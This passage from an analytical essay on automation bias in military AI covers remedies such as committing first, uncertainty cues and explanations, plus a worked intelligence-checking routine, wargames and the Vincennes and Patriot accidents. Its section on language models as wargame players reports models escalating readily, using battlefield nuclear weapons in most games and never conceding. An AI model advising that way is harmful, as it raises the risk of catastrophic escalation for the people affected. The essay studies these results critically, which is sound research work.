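The evidence is much less clear on how long such lessons last. The Skitka and Bahner studies tested students immediately after training, and the French pupils were tested only two days later. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, found that a failure affects users more strongly than a period of faultless operation, which is a reason to hope that people will remember one. But an officer might take a course in January and not meet a serious AI error until November. Armies could easily measure what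 she remembers by then.

### Changing how people work

An army could instead change the procedure so that checking depends less on memory and willpower. For example, it could make users commit to a judgement before they see the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar designs on 199 people choosing ingredient swaps to make meals healthier. People relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when they saw the advice and an explanation straight away, but they disliked the designs that worked best.

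Committing to an answer first can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, those who recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first also doesn't always stop people from deferring to the AI. Participants in the aircraft task in *What is Human in Judgment?* answered first, and some still gave up correct answers. A first judgement is most useful when the user is skilled at the task, since otherwise she may end up defending a guess.

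There is better evidence for showing users how uncertain the AI's advice is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 doctors, all trained in using AI, to see ChatGPT's advice either alone or with two indicators of its accuracy. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The second was an accuracy rating for the particular case, shown with a traffic light, which the researchers calculated by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families. ChatGPT's advice again contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Doctors who saw the indicators scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

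This is a worthwhile gain for a cue that takes seconds to read, but it may be smaller outside the trial. The researchers planted the errors themselves, so the three rating models were not especially likely to share them. When a model makes its own mistake, other models trained on similar text may make the same mistake and show a green light.

Explanations of AI output are the most popular remedy but have the weakest record. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites a trial in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* reports that explanations did not fully reverse this loss. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, warns that explanations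 can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. A language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so readers learn little about whether an answer is right from how sensible its explanation sounds.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how easily a study can make explanations look better than they are. Participants received advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. They relied on it appropriately, following it when it was right and overriding it when it was wrong, in 61.8 per cent of trials. Adding an explanation and a breakdown of the advice by type of data raised this to 66.9 per cent, but someone who followed every recommendation without reading it would have scored 75 per cent. The additions changed how often people followed the AI but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

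Explanations should help more if they point the user to evidence she can check herself, such as the original satellite photograph and the time it was taken.

### Checking an invented intelligence report

Suppose an AI system sends an analyst this summary at 6 a.m.: "A missile brigade has left its garrison and is preparing to launch. Confidence: 90 per cent. Sources: a satellite photograph and three written reports." She has a routine of six questions, and the times given for them below are rough guesses.

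| Question | Minutes | Error it can catch | Error it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the photograph show, before I read the summary closely? | 4 | A conclusion that the image does not support | A decoy that fools people and software alike |
| Which words describe something seen, and which are inferences? | 2 | A guess presented as a fact | A false observation |
| Do the original reports say this? | 6 | A mistranslation or an invented detail | An original that is itself false |
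| Where did each report get its information? | 8 | One report counted three times | Lies planted through separate channels |
| What would we see if this were only an exercise? | 5 | A harmless explanation that nobody considered | An attack disguised as an exercise |
| Can someone with other data, who has not read the summary, confirm it? | 15 | A fault in the data the system used | A change after the check |

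The analyst separates the observation, "has left its garrison", from the inference, "preparing to launch". The photograph shows empty vehicle shelters, so she writes "brigade gone, reason unknown". When she opens the reports, she finds that one is a local resident's post saying the brigade had gone to "the range", which the software translated as "the launch area". The other two reports repeat his post.

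That discovery changes the odds a great deal. Suppose she thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a launch before any report arrived, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that each report is three times as likely to appear if a launch is coming as if it is not. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, to 27 to 9, or a 75 per cent chance. If all three come from one post, they multiply the odds only by 3, to 3 to 9, or a 25 per cent chance, and the mistranslation lowers that figure further.

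She then sees that the brigade has exercised in the same week for the past two years, and a colleague who works with radar data finds its vehicles at the training range. She reports a probable exercise. The same checks could mislead her if the other side were using its usual exercise as cover for an attack, so she also asks the colleague to look again at noon.

The routine takes 40 minutes. An analyst who receives 50 summaries a day would need more than 33 hours to apply it to all of them, so a unit has to reserve it for reports that could lead someone to use force. If she has only ten minutes, she should probably trace the sources, since that changed the estimate so much, and tell her commander which checks she skipped. The routine also starts only when a summary arrives, so it can't catch an attack that the software missed. To catch one, somebody has to check a sample of the raw images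 on which the system reported nothing.

### Asking only for evidence in favour

Even extensive checking may not help a user who asks the AI only for evidence that supports her view. Suppose the database holds 40 reports on the brigade, of which eight suggest a launch, 20 suggest an exercise and 12 are irrelevant. If she types "find evidence that the brigade is preparing to launch", the AI may return only the eight that suggest a launch. Each is genuine and accurately summarised, but together they make her more confident in the less likely explanation.

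Even specialists find it persuasive when an AI agrees with them. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, a study cited in *Confirmation bias* (2025), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. They were more likely to accept a wrong AI estimate when it matched their own mistake. Language models can have a confirmation bias too, so an AI agent that searches by itself may show one without any prompting from the user. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) aims to measure and reduce this bias in language models.

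The analyst can avoid some of this by asking "what could explain the empty garrison?" before she names her own theory, then asking for the best evidence for each explanation in a separate conversation. She still has to weigh the answers against each other, because an AI asked for counter-evidence will usually find some, even if it is weak. The extra questions take only a few minutes, and a software designer could build them into the search page so analysts don't have to remember them.

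### From the laboratory to a headquarters

The doctors in the 2025 trial had an average of twelve and a half minutes for each patient, much longer than air defence crews can usually expect. Time pressure does not always make people defer more to AI. Among the pathologists, it seemed to reduce the influence of an AI estimate that matched their own error. But a crew with 30 seconds to decide cannot check the output thoroughly, so it depends on what trainers and engineers did beforehand.

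In a Berlin experiment, 32 engineering students ran a version of the spacecraft simulation by day and again after more than 20 hours awake. In their last session, the aid gave one false diagnosis. Surprisingly, only one of the 16 students who saw it at night followed it, compared with seven of the 16 who saw it by day. The tired students took longer and checked more, apparently to compensate, while their reactions on a side task slowed. This is good evidence that one sleepless night does not automatically make people defer to a machine, but it provides little evidence about a staff in its third week of war that has too much to do and cannot neglect side tasks.

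AI errors are also much more frequent in these experiments than in a good military system. Half of the cases in Qazi and colleagues' flawed-advice group contained an error, which gave the doctors several chances to become suspicious. People check a reliable system less, so a course that works when half the advice is wrong may work less well when only one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong.

Rank is the hardest condition to reproduce with students. Skitka drew lots to decide who would be pilot and who co-pilot, so neither had any authority over the other outside the room. A lieutenant who doubts an AI assessment may have to contradict a colonel who has already endorsed it. Agreeing with both the colonel and the AI is easy to justify afterwards. Training her to find the error achieves nothing if she doesn't report it. An army could test the effect of rank in a staff exercise by planting a false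 AI report, having the commander praise it in half of the runs, and counting how often junior officers who find the error report it.

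## Wargames with experts and with language models

In a wargame, people play leaders or commanders in a crisis, and the organisers record their decisions. Armed forces have long used such games to train officers and explore plans. In a wargame experiment, researchers run the same game many times and randomly vary a feature, such as whether a team has a certain weapon. Researchers have no nuclear war between states to observe, so these games are the nearest substitute for watching leaders approach one.

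Wargame players spend hours arguing with colleagues, which is closer to a cabinet meeting than labelling aircraft alone at a screen is. They also seem to pay more attention. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), 97.5 per cent of players answered questions about the crisis correctly, against 73 per cent of people who read about the same crisis in a survey.

### A cyber weapon in a nuclear crisis

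Schneider cites this wargame as her own evidence that overconfidence in technology is dangerous. The game had 580 players in 115 teams, in places including Stanford, the US Naval War College, Norway and Argentina. More than half the players had at least 15 years of professional experience. Each team acted as the cabinet of an invented country whose nuclear-armed neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region. In a second, more dangerous crisis, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

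The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon that could stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. They told some teams that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. A team could be in either condition, both or neither.

| Team's situation | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Cyber attack on nuclear command, second crisis | Nuclear use, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the weapon | 41% | 82% | 21% |
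| Has the weapon and is vulnerable to one | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Is vulnerable only | 28% | about 30% (both rows together) | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, nine of 97 teams did, and all nine had the cyber weapon. Only about half the teams had it, so this result would occur by chance well under 1 per cent of the time. The difference between 21 and 11 per cent is weak evidence because it reflects only a few teams.

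In the second crisis, 43 teams described a plan to disable or destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these plans, 39 included the cyber weapon, and 19 of those combined it with other operations, such as air strikes.

It is less clear that these teams were overconfident. They had good reason to expect the weapon to work, because the researchers had told them it had a high probability of success. But the researchers had also said that nobody knew how long the effect would last, and many players seem to have given this little weight. The teams without the weapon are better evidence of overconfidence. About 30 per cent of them planned a cyber attack on the neighbour's nuclear command system, even though the researchers had told them they had no access to it.

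Teams that feared a cyber attack on their own command system were no quicker to use nuclear weapons, and many players said the fear held them back. But some of these teams planned to let junior commanders or machines launch nuclear weapons. One team told its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network. Under that order, an officer who mistook a software fault for a cyber attack could start a nuclear war that nobody in the cabinet wanted. Such a mistake would lead to accidental war much more directly than overrating a cyber weapon would.

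The results also depend on the scenario and the rules. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* describes American games in which decision-makers were surprisingly reluctant to use cyber weapons, even when the crisis turned into armed conflict. In the 2023 game, no opponent responded to a team's plan, so we cannot tell whether the cyber attack would have led to war. The players were volunteers and risked nothing. One player acting as head of state wanted to use nuclear weapons and reported that the rest of the team had responded with impeachment, though a real cabinet could not do this in an afternoon.

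### Did nuclear experts choose differently?

Schneider writes in her 2026 article that players with limited nuclear expertise were more likely to use the cyber weapon and to attack the enemy's nuclear arsenal. This is the closest her argument comes to evidence that educating leaders would work. The 2023 study left the role of expertise to future research, but its supplementary data allow a rough check of her claim. They show how many teams in the second crisis had at least one nuclear expert and what those teams did. Subtracting these figures from the totals gives the figures for teams without one.

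| Second crisis | 48 teams with a nuclear expert | 49 teams without one |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack on nuclear command | 28 (58%) | 32 (65%) |
| Nuclear alert | 39 (81%) | 40 (82%) |
| Nuclear use | 6 (13%) | 3 (6%) |

The difference in cyber attacks is in the direction Schneider describes, and the difference in nuclear use is in the opposite direction, but either could easily be chance. The first row is based on 60 teams using the cyber attack. The supplementary data give a total of 67, but this appears to be a mistake, because the breakdowns by venue, age and gender each add up to 60, which also fits the percentages in the article better. If 67 were right, 80 per cent of the teams without an expert would have used the cyber attack, and the difference would probably be real.

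The researchers also ran the game at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, with technical nuclear experts and people starting careers in nuclear policy. Seven of the 11 teams there planned the cyber attack, about the same share as in the whole sample.

One expert among five players may not change a team's plan, and Schneider may have found a clearer pattern among individuals. Even a clearer pattern would be weak evidence that a course would help, because the experts, like the West Point cadets, may have differed from other people to begin with. A new president also will not gain the experts' years of experience in a two-day briefing.

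Nuclear strategy is also a different subject from the limits of the technology, which Schneider wants leaders to learn. In this game, the cyber experts knew most about those limits. Teams with a cyber expert planned the attack in 60 per cent of cases, and teams without one in 63 per cent.

### An AI weapon in the Taiwan Strait

Another game dealt directly with an AI weapon. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), including Schneider, gave 214 national security experts in 48 teams a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Chinese militia boats are crowding an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan, and the group's commander wants to switch on a new AI defence system. The system can choose targets and fire by itself, or leave the decision to fire to a person. The players advise the president on whether and how to use it.

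The researchers told some teams that the system had judged threats correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time in tests, and told others 95 to 99 per cent. They also described the crew as having either basic or thorough training. Neither difference had a statistically detectable effect on what the experts recommended.

The game did not test whether two of Schneider's three measures work, although its results seem to count against them. The training was a detail about an imaginary crew, and nobody trained the players. The description of a well-trained crew also mentioned safety tests under stressful conditions, so it combined training with safety engineering. The accident was scripted. In the second half of the game, the president turns on the system regardless of the team's advice, and it fires on the boats and kills Chinese fishermen, however accurate the system is and however good the crew.

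The game tested whether advisers consider accuracy and training when they decide how much freedom to give a weapon. They had good reason to, since the worse system made at least three times as many mistakes as the better one. But with about 24 teams in each group, the researchers could reliably have detected only a difference of around 40 percentage points or more in how often teams chose an option. They could easily have missed a difference of 20 points, which would matter a great deal in a real crisis.

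The experts did plan differently when China seemed ready to exploit the accident than when it called for calm. In *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, people with at least ten years of national security experience played randomised crisis games in 2023. How much AI a rival power used had no observable effect on their strategy.

Experienced people may care more about what an adversary is doing than about either side's software. That is often sensible, but it could also mean that engineers carefully measure a weapon's error rate and put it in the briefing without affecting the decision. Educating leaders might help most by teaching them to ask what an error rate means for the orders they are about to give. For instance, a system that is right 80 per cent of the time would misjudge about ten of the 50 boats it faced.

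### Language models as players

Lamparth and his colleagues also had three language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulate teams of experts in the same crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than the humans to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, so they were not simply more warlike. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets for a person to approve.

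GPT-3.5 recommended firing at Chinese vessels more often when the researchers gave it the president's priorities, even though these included avoiding escalation. Describing all the players as strict pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change any model's behaviour. A staff officer using one of these models to rehearse a particular foreign leader's response might therefore get much the same answer for any leader.

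In a study published the same year, Rivera and colleagues, again including Schneider, had five models play eight countries over 14 simulated days. All five escalated at first, and some moves towards violence were sudden and hard to predict. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare.

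Small changes to the instructions can alter such results considerably. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran a version of this game with a small model that had little safety training. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the model's average escalation score by only 8 per cent. Making it write down ways to de-escalate before each move lowered the score by 57 per cent and stopped its nuclear attacks. Reducing the randomness of its answers also helped.

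Elbaum and Panter's results with a language model may not apply to human leaders, but they suggest an experiment with human teams. Researchers could give some teams a lecture on escalation and require others to write down a way out of the crisis before choosing an action. They would also have to check whether the second group still protected the country's interests. Elbaum and Panter did not measure how well the model achieved its national goals, so a player who always backed down would get an excellent score.

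### Nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games

More recent models also escalated readily. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a game in which GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering.

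Comparing this 95 per cent with the 9 per cent of human teams that used nuclear weapons in the cyber game does not show that models are readier than people to use them, because the two figures cover different numbers of decisions. Each human team made one plan for that crisis, while Payne's games averaged almost 16 turns with two players, or about 31 decisions. If every decision carried an independent 9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 95 per cent of such games would include it. This calculation is simplified, since decisions in a crisis are not independent and people might become more careful as the crisis went on.

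Payne's finding about deadlines is more useful for safety testing. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every match against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three quarters of its matches. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios. Still, a tester who tried only games without a deadline would have missed the change in behaviour.

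Payne also built accidents into the game. Occasionally the software replaced a player's chosen action with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was a mistake. All-out nuclear war broke out three times, twice because of such an accident. In one case, GPT-5.2 had chosen nuclear strikes limited to military targets in the disputed territory, and the accident turned them into a full nuclear attack. Payne set the accident rate, so it isn't evidence of how often real systems fail. But the game illustrates why an error is more dangerous when leaders have already escalated close to war, which has little to do with how well they understand AI.

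Panda and Reddie suggest that the models learned to escalate from what people publish about nuclear strategy. Much of that writing concerns threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts are less likely to end up in training data. If this is right, engineers might make a model's advice more cautious by changing its training data. The language of the game may matter too. Payne ran every game in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) asks whether cultural associations in other languages could strengthen a model's restraint.

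All these results go out of date quickly. Developers have already replaced the models in Payne's study with newer ones, so a military staff would have to repeat the tests on whatever version it planned to use.

### Would a leader follow the advice?

The political scientist P. W. Singer argues that studies like Payne's examine the wrong danger. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), he writes that no political leader would hand the most important decision of her life to a machine, or follow its advice against her own judgement, and that authoritarian rulers would be even less willing to share that power. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned using AI for nuclear decisions. That is reassuring, although a government might not advertise such a project.

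Singer thinks overconfident humans may cause more miscalculation than machine errors do. He also expects AI to feed an arms race, mislead leaders through fake images and faulty analysis, and guide weapons that leave less time to respond. Manoeuvring missiles that approach undetected could cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten, which is too short for any leader to work through a long list of checks.

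He is probably right that leaders will not obey a machine that contradicts them. Advice that agrees with them is a greater risk, as it was for the pathologists. The cyber game also gives some reason to doubt that people would never delegate a launch. Real ministers would face laws and public opinion that the players did not, but some teams considered automating the launch out of fear of losing control of their weapons rather than any great faith in machines.

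The best test would be a game in which human leaders receive AI advice, some of it wrong. Neither the cyber game nor the Taiwan game gave its players an AI adviser. The European Leadership Network, a think tank, has called for more experimental games with teams of people and machines, because AI's influence on people making hard decisions matters so much. Researchers could give every team the same false report of missile preparations, tell half that it came from an AI system and half that it came from an analyst, and see which teams asked for the original evidence. They could also vary whether the report supported the plan the team's leader already preferred.

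### How to test the education of leaders

None of these games taught a randomly chosen half of a group of senior leaders about AI and then compared the two halves' crisis decisions. The cyber game would be a convenient place to start because the Hoover Institution publishes the game's materials, and teachers already use it in university seminars and policy training camps. An instructor could randomly choose which teams get a lesson on the limits of cyber weapons before they play and which get it afterwards.

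The obstacle is the number of players needed. Suppose 85 per cent of teams with the cyber weapon would normally use it, and the lesson reduced this to 65 per cent. Researchers would need about 73 teams in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting the change. With two groups and five players to a team, that is about 730 people, which is more than took part in the whole 2023 study and far more senior officials than anyone is likely to recruit.

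Researchers could learn more from a smaller group by asking each player for a private decision before the discussion begins, since a team of five would then give five answers instead of one. They would still need to record the team's final decision, because ministers can defer to rank and keep quiet about their doubts as easily as lieutenants can.

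## Accident investigations of automated weapons and nuclear warning systems

Accident investigators study crews who had real weapons and believed they were under attack, whereas players in a wargame know that nobody will die. Computer recordings sometimes let investigators compare what a machine displayed with what its operators thought they saw. But investigators know the outcome, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they did at the time.

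### What Aegis displayed on the *Vincennes*

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The ship carried Aegis, a system that uses a powerful radar and computers to track many aircraft at once and guide missiles to them. At 10:17 local time, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. Seven minutes later, the *Vincennes* shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

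The official inquiry does not support later claims that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the flight almost second by second. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and an operator had labelled this one "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) make the claim in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *What is Human in Judgment?* repeats it and treats the case as algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected a correct identification.

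| | On the tapes | What the captain heard or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Type | None | F-14 fighter |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet | Descending |
| Speed | Rising slowly, to about 385 knots | Increasing |
| Transponder code | Mode III, 6760 | Mode II, 1100 |
| Route | Inside the air corridor, about 3 miles off centre | Off the line that airliners usually followed |

A transponder is a radio that answers a query with a code. Airliners reply in Mode III, but Iranian military aircraft had used it too, so the code 6760 suggested a civilian flight but did not prove it. Aegis therefore gave the crew accurate measurements, but it did not identify the aircraft as civilian, so the crew had no correct identification to reject.

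The mistaken F-14 identification came from an awkwardly designed query device. The sailor responsible for identification pointed it at the aircraft during take-off, but its listening area did not follow the aircraft. It stayed on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, and a military aircraft on the ground there probably answered, with unusual weather carrying the signal to the ship. The sailor saw code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced an F-14. Somebody then put "F-14" on the large screen in front of the captain. One officer stood up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to show that he had heard.

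When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, another sailor began calling out that it was descending. Three colleagues agreed, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed the reports on without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. He said he had worked with these people and had no reason to doubt them. Training him to question computers would not have helped much, because his mistake was to trust his colleagues instead of checking the computer.

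### Why the crew got the altitude wrong

Navy doctors suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they already expect. Fogarty also thought the sailor might have called out the range, which really was falling, and that listeners mistook it for altitude. Several of the crew remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the tapes showed the aircraft at that height only after the missiles had hit it and it was falling into the sea.

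In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) discusses another possibility, that the crew looked up the wrong aircraft. Aegis first tracked the airliner as number 4474, then automatically changed its number to 4131, and 4474 passed to an American naval aircraft that was descending to land on a carrier. Anyone who then looked up 4474 would have seen the descending naval aircraft. Fogarty's timeline shows that one operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The ship later reported that its "F-14" had been flying at 445 knots, which is much closer to that aircraft's speed than to the airliner's. This may be a coincidence, and one brief look cannot explain everyone's mistake.

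The display also made the mistake easier to make. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had served on ships with earlier systems during the Vietnam War. In the mid-1970s he argued for an indicator of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. RCA left it out, so operators had to remember an aircraft's earlier altitude and compare it with the current one. After the accident, Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screen, and Crowe suggested examining a display that would show "ascending" or "descending".

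Nobody knows whether such a display would have saved the airliner, and three officers with the same recordings drew different conclusions about the decision to fire. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably had not settled the matter, since the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered any warnings. Fogarty wrote that the captain might have held fire if he had relied only on the computer's data.

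The captain of the nearby frigate *Sides* watched the same aircraft climb to 11,000 feet and judged that it was no threat, partly because it was not emitting a fighter's radar signals. The comparison is imperfect because his ship was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards him.

The *Vincennes* had been sent out early and had missed two of the usual exercises for the region. In the month before the accident, American ships in the area challenged 150 contacts, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners, although more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week. A crew that judged the air traffic by these challenges would have greatly underestimated how many of the aircraft around it were harmless. Fogarty recommended exercises in which some of the approaching drones behaved like airliners, which would give crews practice in holding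 fire.

The errors persisted after the engagement. The ship reported that it had destroyed an F-14, and Crowe initially told the public that the aircraft had been diving outside its corridor, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. If Iran had retaliated that afternoon, Washington would have had to respond while still believing much of this.

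### Patriot's two wrong targets

Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each launch, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and, about ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard the two aircraft. Between these accidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and its pilot fired a missile at the battery, but nobody was killed.

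In the first accident, Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. A battery could fire at such a missile in self-defence. According to the British inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the aircraft's transponder but got no reply, probably because the transponder had failed. The query was a poor check, since neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would reply. The inquiry also found that the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, when they should have reflected the threat from Iraq.

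John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes what happened next in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the Tornado accident, commanders wanted a second look before each launch, so they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Then interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them to fire. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so one fired at once. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the Patriot missile's own radar picked up the F/A-18.

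An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight. In his view, the crews had reacted quickly and trusted the system, as the Army had taught them to do.

After the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot appeared to have performed well, the Army cut crews' training and assigned less experienced soldiers to operate it. Trainers concentrated on drills that prepared soldiers to join the duty rota and gave them little practice in diagnosing problems when the display was confusing. Hawley had warned about relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and an investigator who read it after the accidents told him that he had predicted everything. A warning written beforehand is better evidence than an explanation produced afterwards, though people seldom go back to old papers whose predictions failed.

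Operational tests had also revealed the risk of mistaking an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army neither corrected it nor taught operators about it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote in 2005 that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed the system's poor identification of friendly aircraft, which exercises had already exposed. More testing would not have prevented these accidents unless someone had been required to act on the results.

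The Army has since accepted that Patriot can be wrong. It added oversight of firing decisions, put situations like those of 2003 into its courses and taught operators to question the system's classifications. These changes are close to what Schneider recommends. But by 2017 the courses were not much longer, soldiers still moved on before they became proficient, and similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley was no longer sure what training would be adequate for supervising such a system. Like Bainbridge, he doubts that people can watch an automated system for hours and then step in correctly within a minute.

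The most immediate remedy came after the F/A-18 accident, when the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units fired no more missiles in that campaign, which prevented further accidents. But the restriction also left troops with little protection from ballistic missiles, which may arrive before a distant headquarters can give permission to fire, although Iraq happened not to launch any more.

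### Similar automation, two doctrines

Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. In both systems, either people or software can identify contacts, and launches can either require a person's approval or happen automatically under human supervision. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default. The Navy assigned several sailors to identify a contact, even when software could do it, and reminded them that the equipment might be wrong.

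Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army built in a bias towards the machine and the Navy a bias towards human judgement, and that either can lead to disaster. The Army's bias did not depend entirely on Patriot's operating mode. The news site Breaking Defense reports that Patriot was in automatic mode when it hit the Tornado, but Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents a person in semi-automatic mode confirmed the wrong target. A crew that approves everything delays the process by a second or two but does little to prevent such errors.

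The Navy's scepticism was also less cautious than it sounds. The quoted 1991 training manual tells sailors that a missing transponder reply may be due to faulty equipment, but that if time is short and no correct reply comes, they must assume the contact is an enemy. Under that rule, the crew of an Aegis ship might well have fired at the Tornado too. Officers who learn to doubt a machine still need to know what to do while they are in doubt, and holding fire by default leads to very different accidents from firing by default.

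These cases cannot show which doctrine is safer, because the two services had different missions and nobody has counted how many aircraft each correctly did not fire on. Another case occurred in December 2024, a month after the study appeared, when the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected.

### Mistakes made before the crew arrived

Ding argues that investigators start too late in a system's history. Fogarty's report mentions the captain of the *Vincennes* more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the contractor for the ship's Aegis system. Ding traces such accidents to the "waterfall" method of buying software, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and the people who will use it try it only near the end. By then it is too expensive to change the basic design. According to Jaffe,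 RCA sent the Navy a specification for Aegis, and the Navy responded with a single meeting of a few hours.

His clearest example is a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. In February 1991 it failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, but it could not store one tenth exactly and lost about 0.000000095 seconds at each count. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts:

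3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the system looked for it in the wrong part of the sky. Restarting the computer would have cleared the error. Engineers knew about the problem and had written a correction, but they assumed nobody would run a battery for so long. A few days before the attack, the Patriot office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

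Crews could not have detected the missing Scud by watching the screen more closely. But a precise instruction, such as to restart the system every eight hours, could have saved the soldiers' lives while the crews waited for the corrected software. Useful education about a machine's limits can be as narrow as a single instruction.

Ding finds the same pattern in the collision of the destroyer *John S. McCain* with a tanker in 2017, which killed ten sailors. The ship had new touch-screen controls that let sailors at different stations take over the steering. Its captain found some of the automated functions hard to understand and often used a backup mode, which removed safeguards. The company that developed the controls had not consulted the Navy's experts on how people use equipment. In a Navy survey after the collision, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

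For contrast, Ding describes planning software that the US Air Force used during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Kessel Run, the unit that developed it, had worked with users from the start. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the unit repaired it within 12 hours with the users' help.

Ding shows convincingly that some errors that looked like the crew's started with a contractor. His evidence that the buying method caused the accidents is weaker. The armed forces bought most of their software this way, including systems that never hurt anyone, and Kabul was a single 17-day operation using a program that fired no weapons. A fair test would compare accident rates per hour of use across many systems developed each way. Users also cannot foresee everything, and Ding doubts that constant updates suit nuclear command systems, where an untested change could be disastrous.

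### False alarms of nuclear attack

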